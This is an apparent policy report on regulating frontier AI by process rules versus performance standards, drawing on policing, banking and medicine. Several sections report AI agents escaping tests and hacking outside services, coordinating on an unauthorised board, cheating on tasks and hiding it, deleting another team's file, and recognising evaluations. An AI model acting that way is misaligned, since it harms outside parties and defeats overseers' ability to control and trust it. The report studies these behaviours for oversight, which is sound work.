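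People also break narrow rules when nobody checks, although precise rules make checking easier. Police departments elsewhere in America arrested people on a match alone, contrary to their own standards. British inspectors found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, according to CaraComp.

**Outcome metrics reveal problems that procedures miss, but they often don't change conduct on their own.** The evidence that they reveal such problems is the strongest here, with clear examples from policing, credit, banking and medicine. In most cases, a bad result led to little change until a court, a legislature or another regulator stepped in. Criticism from customers or the public can be enough, though. Epic released a better sepsis model without a regulator forcing it to, and Essex Police paused its cameras after a study it had commissioned itself.

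**Standards give way when users have to give up something valuable to meet them.** British police chiefs raised their match threshold, lost most of their possible matches, and then reversed the decision. Detroit's detectives gave up far more of their searches, yet the rules there have held. This may be because the British chiefs could reverse their own decision, while Detroit's department has to wait out a court settlement. That explanation is only a reasonable guess, since there is just one clear case on each side.

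**Both kinds of rule fail when the regulated party controls the evidence.** New York employers could withhold bad audits. German loan officers could leave unfavourable information out of a model. Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the national face-search system more than a year after police chiefs did. Performance standards have the same weakness. Before the Volkswagen scandal, truck engine makers had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, then allegedly changed the fuel mix on the road.

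A rule can still work when the organization it governs controls the evidence. Essex, for example, commissioned an independent test and acted on it. But outsiders can't tell whether such a rule is working. The Metropolitan Police's very low count of false alerts may well be right, but an independent check would make it far more persuasive.

### Was it the rule or the enforcement?

Enforcement could explain much of the difference between these cases. The best evidence comes from New York City's hiring law. City staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Both groups were applying the same law, so the difference came from how hard they looked and perhaps how strictly they read the law.

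The comparison between the two police departments is less clear. New York's policy, like Detroit's, says that a match is only a lead and can't justify an arrest by itself. Detroit runs far fewer searches and a court can enforce its rules, but those rules are also stricter, and two wrongful arrests there drew publicity. This makes it impossible to separate the effects of the wording, the court and the publicity.

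Enforcement effort can't fully explain when each kind of rule worked. German supervisors worked hard on approving models and still missed the low predictions, because they examined models one at a time. Large penalties aren't enough either, because they deter only firms that expect to get caught. Coglianese and Nash note that the truck-engine makers' settlement was the largest the EPA had collected at the time. Volkswagen cheated anyway, and later faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

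Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. Applying the traffic-light test takes little more than counting the days when a bank's losses exceeded its model's estimate. Judging the quality of a company's risk plan takes expertise, and the American food inspectors mostly couldn't do it. A performance standard may therefore be easier to enforce where the measurement is reliable, which would make it look better than a process rule even if both worked equally well with the same enforcement effort.

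Better technology is another rival explanation. Wilding and Boffey report that after a 2021 upgrade to Britain's national face-search algorithm, tests showed a seven-fold increase in correct matches, although no legal limit on errors had forced the change. A rule that took effect that year could easily have got the credit. Even the most accurate face-matching system in March 2025 was 358 times as likely to produce a false match for a West African woman over 65 as for an Eastern European man between 35 and 50, according to figures that CaraComp takes from the Federation of American Scientists.

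Most of the other comparisons have similar problems. Compliance was better for British live cameras than for retrospective searches, but the cameras also use much smaller watchlists and operate in public. Clinics chose whether to buy the older mammogram software. The comparison of German banks' predictions for the same company is much stronger, but it shows what happens when a prediction affects a bank's capital and gives little evidence on whether a performance standard would have done better. The Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned women to a screening method, and the lending experiment randomly assigned companies to more or less discretion, but no case randomly assigned organisations to a process rule or a performance standard.

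The choice of cases may also be misleading. Rules attract attention when something goes wrong, and a list of famous failures can't show which type of rule fails more often. Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review that governments should examine the full consequences of performance standards and of their alternatives.

A regulator could cheaply test whether enforcement increases compliance. New York could have written to a random half of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, asked whether they used a covered tool, and promised to follow up. If the letters raised the share publishing an audit from 5% to 15%, the city would have had a nearly 80% chance of detecting the difference by comparing the two halves. Comparing types of rule would take a larger trial, in which some employers had to publish their impact ratios, others had to meet a minimum ratio, and the regulator put the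 same effort into inspecting both groups.

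## What current frontier AI rules require

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier models, New York had a law about to take effect, and six American companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Between them, these rules make companies write safety plans, test their models, report incidents and hire auditors. None sets a maximum level of harm or a minimum test result, so none is a performance standard.

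### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but its separate duties for general-purpose models already apply. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A company must notify the Commission while still developing such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

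The company then has four further duties, set out in RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, and in the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it.
- Record and report serious incidents.
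- Protect the model with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The evaluation requirement is a duty to measure, because the company must produce results but no result counts as a failure. The risk duty is management-based, and incident reporting is an ordinary process rule. The cybersecurity duty sets no numerical threshold for "adequate", although it is worded like a performance standard.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail. Companies that don't sign must show in another adequate way that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. They decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report incidents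 within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The tiers are close to pass marks, but the company chooses them. The Commission receives the safety framework but doesn't have to approve it before release, whereas the FDA must approve a change plan.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code (*Article 92*). It can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

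These powers make the EU's rules stronger than the listed duties alone would. If a Commission evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards even from a company that has completed all its paperwork. This is the closest current frontier rules come to a limit on results. But the Commission decides case by case, so a company can't know beforehand how much risk is too much.

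A recall may also achieve less than it would for a car. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

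The reporting duty has already failed at least once. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. A regulator that relies on companies to report can easily miss the ones that don't, as with New York City's hiring audits.

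### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- describe in it how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft
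- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly sales up to $600 million.

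The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise. It could set lax thresholds and comply by meeting them, or loosen a strict threshold later, as British police chiefs did with face matching. Unlike the police chiefs, the company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. These thresholds determine only which risks the company has to manage, and the law doesn't set an acceptable probability of such an event.

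The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow and could leave out serious warnings. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If an agent hacked another company and hurt nobody, the developer would generally have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a general limit on results with no numerical threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, faster than California requires, and a new office in the state's Department of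 Financial Services will oversee the companies. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

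1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

According to Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, the accord's first layer includes a duty to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this sets a limit of zero on one kind of harm. But the accord doesn't require anyone to measure how often that harm happens, and it has no penalty if it does.

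The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

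Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump praised the companies' self-policing and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start". The text leaves open whether the commitments will become law.

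The auditors are another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the objection is still a good one. New York City defined independence in its hiring law, and the State Comptroller still found potential violations involving auditors who may not have been independent. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could settle these questions, but they would be writing the rules for their own auditors.

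The internal team and the board committee also need the power to stop something. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's board used its power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an independent trust can appoint most of Anthropic's directors, although the company's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Nobody yet knows how well that arrangement would survive a similar fight.

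### The duties sorted

| Rule | Duty | Kind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model | Duty to measure | Up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Process (management-based) | Same |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | Process | Same |
| EU AI Act | Provide adequate cybersecurity | Process, since it has no pass mark | Same |
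| EU Code of Practice | Set risk tiers and stay within acceptable ones | Process (management-based), with limits the company chooses | None of its own, but signatories use it to show they comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Process (management-based) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Summarise risk assessments and their results | Duty to measure | Same |
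| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents | Process | Same |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Process | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Set up controls, an internal team and a board committee | Process | None |
| White House accord | Have an outsider assess the controls | Duty to measure | None |

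The duties to measure are also process rules, because none sets a result that the company must achieve. The accord's audit also does not assess harm directly. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, but the company may have designed them to do too little.

### Why a capability threshold isn't a limit on harm

Frontier AI companies had their own safety policies before these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all call for added safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon needs filters on its answers, checks on who is using it, and better protection against theft.

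In a hypothetical example, a company adds safeguards to any model that can give useful answers to at least half of a set of dangerous questions. With those safeguards, a model above the threshold can be safer than one below it.

| Model | Useful answers without safeguards | Share of questions that get past the safeguards | Useful answers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, below the threshold | 40% | 100% (it has none) | 40% |
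| B, above the threshold | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |

Model B is much more capable, but a person who wants to do harm gets far less help from it (0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014). A performance standard would cap the value in the last column, and model A would fail a cap of 2%. Even that cap would limit harm only indirectly, because harm also depends on how many people ask and what they do with the answers.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

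Acting on a forecast makes sense because safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the announcement doesn't specify how much harm faster research has caused or how much the company would accept. Outsiders also can't easily test what a company expects of models it hasn't built.

Capability thresholds are still useful. They require a company to decide what it will do before it has a finished model and a launch date, when caution is easier. SB 53 also lets the state hold a company to its published policy. Their weakness is that the company usually sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

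### What should replace or improve these rules?

Coglianese and Crum would keep the management-based approach. They compare fixed requirements to guardrails, which work on a road whose route is known, and management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold. One general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and new versions arrive every few months, so a regulator can't list every hazard in advance. I think this is a convincing reason not to write detailed technical rules now. But regulators would still have to supervise the companies, and American food inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge the plans they were inspecting.

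*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe, and closely supervise how companies apply them. As safety practices mature, regulators would turn the principles into specific rules, such as a required protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. The argument rests on three assumptions: the risks are changing and poorly understood, safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them.

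The EU is roughly following this path from broad principles to specific rules. Article 55 is broad, and the Code is more detailed. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows future European standards will be presumed to comply. The risk is that the principles never become specific rules, or that companies write the rules because only they have the knowledge to do so. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build expertise urgently.

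*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends process rules for a different reason: they produce evidence. Governments that wait for proof of harm may wait a long time if the companies hold most of the evidence, and the tobacco industry used demands for more proof to delay regulation. The paper proposes 15 aims for regulation, including registering models, reporting incidents, giving outside assessors access and protecting whistleblowers. These measures mostly don't stop a company from building anything, so fairly little is lost even if the risks turn out to be small.

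Such rules still have to require the right information, as the gaps in Detroit's search logs showed. SB 53's risk summaries could have similar gaps, because a company can summarise a test without giving outsiders enough detail to repeat it.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government license private regulators and hold them to outcomes it sets. Each AI company would have to hire one but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay for technical staff whom governments struggle to recruit. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

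Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as borrowers might choose the bank that rates them most favourably. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that fails. That could work if the government can measure the results and is willing to revoke licences. Doing so after a catastrophe would be too late, so the government would need to measure outcomes that show trouble earlier.

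A 2026 proposal for statistical certification goes furthest towards a performance standard. The regulator would set an acceptable probability of failure for a defined set of conditions, and a tester would calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. Suppose the pass mark is one failure in 1,000 uses. If the tester runs about 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the true rate is probably below the mark, because a system that failed at exactly that rate would get through so many trials only 5% of the time:

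0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company could meet the standard however it liked, and the tester wouldn't need to understand how the model works inside. But the calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Those conditions are much easier to meet for software that reads one kind of scan than for a model that can do almost any task on a computer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

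### Models that nobody has released

Many of these duties apply at release, but a model can cause harm earlier. A company may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before selling it, and faster AI research would happen mainly during this internal use. Models can also cause harm during testing, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

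SB 53 covers part of this period. A large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer also sends the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months, but it publishes its report on a new model only when it deploys the model. The White House accord also applies during training, but it is voluntary.

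Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies before a model is released. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's AI Office has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents the companies had already volunteered to be insufficient.

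Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. He told Soares that using it against unreleased models raises complex questions.

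The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply for a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The text of the EU AI Act offers some support to both sides. Article 55 covers risks that stem from "development", and a recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but recitals only guide interpretation and can't override an article. The research exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and nobody planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face.

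A company that already sells one frontier model in Europe is in a weaker position than Scannell's argument suggests, since it must manage that model's risks whatever happens to the next one. It is less clear whether the rules cover a new model that has never been on sale. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026, and these may settle which reading prevails. Under the official's narrower reading, the Commission could not act on poor containment until a model escaped.

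## Can frontier model safety be measured well enough to regulate?

The traffic-light test for banks' trading models works because each bank produces about 250 results a year and everyone agrees on what a loss is. Frontier models produce plenty of results on common failures, such as an agent cheating on a programming task, but almost none on the rare disasters that governments fear most. A regulator could set pass marks for some of the common failures now, but no practical amount of testing could show that these disasters are unlikely enough.

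### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Even that rate may be too high, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

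*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that regulators should set a maximum failure probability for AI, using aviation as its model. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Proving that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so regulators don't attempt it. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178, instead requires a fully traceable development process, so a process rule supports the numerical target.

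### Why three million trials may count as a thousand

The calculation works only if the trials are representative of real use and independent of one another. Neither condition can be assumed for a general-purpose model.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a small example of the first problem. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and an improved version did much better than the original in the company's own offices. When the same system did the same task for different customers at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

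Small changes in wording matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. People who want to misuse a model will search for wording that works, so their requests won't resemble a random sample. Levy and Perl's method treats failures as accidents and excludes deliberate attacks, so it is better suited to the automatic braking system they demonstrate it on than to a chatbot.

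Test runs are not independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 3,000 times without a failure. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester has run only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.3%, which is 3,000 times as high as one in a million.

Agents can also influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently looking for information about the test itself. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating for several days on an unauthorised message board. Agents that share a message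 board don't act independently, so testing a thousand of them is much closer to running one trial than a thousand.

The test also harmed an outside company, which has no parallel in the older fields. When software misreads a stored X-ray in a test, the patient isn't hurt. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A rule that requires more testing could therefore cause more harm unless it also requires good containment.

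### Models that recognise a test

Testers can avoid that danger by simulating the outside world, but the model may then notice that it is being tested. Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect a laboratory test, whereas a language model may recognize a test from the text it is given. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use. The best model had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, on the scale used for credit models, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

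Running more trials doesn't correct for a model's ability to recognise tests. If a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate will be one in 100,000. Recognition could also raise the measured rate, since a model that treats its environment as a simulation may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone.

Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check. The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

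### What cheating rates can show

Cheating by AI agents is common enough to measure. The security company Gray Swan tests whether agents find shortcuts that satisfy a scoring system without doing the job, or cross boundaries they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covered 20 models in December 2026.

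| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add at most 4 percentage points. One scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, while the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash has to come from at least 16. A regulator could reasonably treat only the second gap as a real difference between the models, at least on tasks like these.

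The low scores also suggest that a pass mark of, say, 10% would be achievable. A regulator would need to keep its test items private, as Gray Swan does, so that developers can't train on them. But a low cheating rate in 25 scenarios provides little evidence about disasters that might happen once in a billion uses.

### Capabilities outgrow the tests

Rules that apply above a capability threshold need a good measure of capability. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, that few of the tasks were very long, and that METR had often guessed how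 long those would take a person.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

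That is awkward for a regulator, because a pass mark depends on the level. If a law added duties at a horizon of 24 hours, a model measured at 24 hours might really be at 10 or 55. If horizons double every four months, an error that large equals nearly five months of progress.

Work that requires judgement is even harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Those results depend on expert graders, who are expensive and may disagree.

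El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that Article 55 of the EU AI Act leaves companies to work out what a state-of-the-art evaluation is. But a particular test written into law would soon be outdated, because models now master new benchmarks within months.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed that. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, so "roughly two" would have been a better description.

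METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public couldn't have made this useful correction from the published report.

The underlying measurement is still rough. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law set a limit of 2, the company and the regulator could disagree about whether the models had exceeded it, and both could defend their answers.

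METR also depended on Anthropic's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the risk report, acknowledges that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. The German central bank, by contrast, could have checked the banks' models using its own register.

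### Release approval

The FDA's change plans are the best precedent for approving a new model, because the company and the regulator agree on the tests and pass marks beforehand. The FDA's practice of comparing a product with an earlier one could also carry over. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute compared it with two of the company's earlier models. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than either. Astra would have failed on this measure under a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last.

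The institute had switched off the filters that block such attacks, so it measured what the model attempted rather than what would have succeeded. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the two tests may measure different things. Either way, whether a model passes could depend on which test a regulator chooses.

The FDA precedent doesn't fit frontier models because the FDA clears a device for an intended use, and a frontier model has thousands of uses. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. Outsiders can't judge how the US government evaluates frontier capabilities, because the White House is keeping its evaluation framework private, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*.

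### Security of model weights

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Counting thefts is a poor way to regulate security, because theft is rare and the company may not notice it. Even if a company really has gone five years without a theft, its annual risk could be as high as 45%, since at that risk it would still have about a 5% chance of five years without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

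A process rule makes more sense here. Detroit's ban on holding a lineup based on a match alone is a good model, because a supervisor can check whether other evidence exists. A regulator could likewise check who can copy the weights and whether large transfers trigger an alarm. But unlike Detroit's detectives, a foreign intelligence service would try to defeat the rules by looking for whatever they left out. The regulator would have to update them often and hire people to attack the company's defences.

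### Usage logs

Detroit's logs counted searches but didn't record what happened as a result. A frontier model's logs would need to link each request to what the model did and any harm that followed. They would also contain private conversations, on a far larger scale than Detroit's, so access would need strict limits.

Nobody could read every transcript, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it infeasible to review them all by hand even for its own evaluations. It used AI reviewers to look for cheating. Suppose such a reviewer checks 10 million sessions a day, catches 90 of the 100 that involve serious misuse, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would then receive about 10,090 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% would be correct. El Filali and Bedar also warn that AI judges have their own biases and blind spots, so the regulator would have to test the reviewer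 with planted cases.

### Human approval of agents' actions

Reviewing 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes a person 83 hours. Under that kind of pressure, people skip the review, as New York's police did with about a third of their face searches in 2025. Even people who do the review often miss errors.

Approval could still work for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared files, sending money or connecting to an outside system. Detroit's rule for lineups works similarly. Approval fails when harm builds up over many ordinary steps. Claude's vending business lost money through repeated discounts and underpriced stock, and a manager approving each sale might have seen nothing alarming.

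### Incident reporting

The FDA's adverse-event reports are the obvious precedent, and they have the same weakness, which is that somebody has to notice a problem before it can be reported. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use if the company does not know that an incident has happened.

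Regulators should therefore also take reports from victims and from the companies that host the models. They would need to set the scope of any investigation themselves. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when many of the key steps took place, and gave its own account of the rest.

Frontier AI incidents can be easier to detect than medical ones because a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into may find traces of the attack. Hospitals have no equivalent outsider to raise the alarm.

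### Misuse after release

Gray Swan also measures how often attempts to get help with biological weapons get past a model's safeguards. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates come from tests, not real misuse. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon.

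Attempts aren't independent in practice. In one set of results from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of those people succeeded at all. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker can do.

To estimate real misuse, a regulator would have to sample conversations that the company's filters did not flag, just as a hospital has to follow up patients whom its sepsis software missed. The comparison is limited because a hospital eventually learns who had sepsis, while an AI company may never learn what someone did with an answer after leaving the chat. The company also can't monitor models whose weights people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

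### Outcomes that regulators could measure now

Several useful rates are high enough to estimate without millions of trials. For example, distinguishing a 2.9% break rate from a 6.2% one takes roughly 600 independent attempts on each model.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard break rate | Independent testers seek forbidden help | Real attackers may be more skilled |
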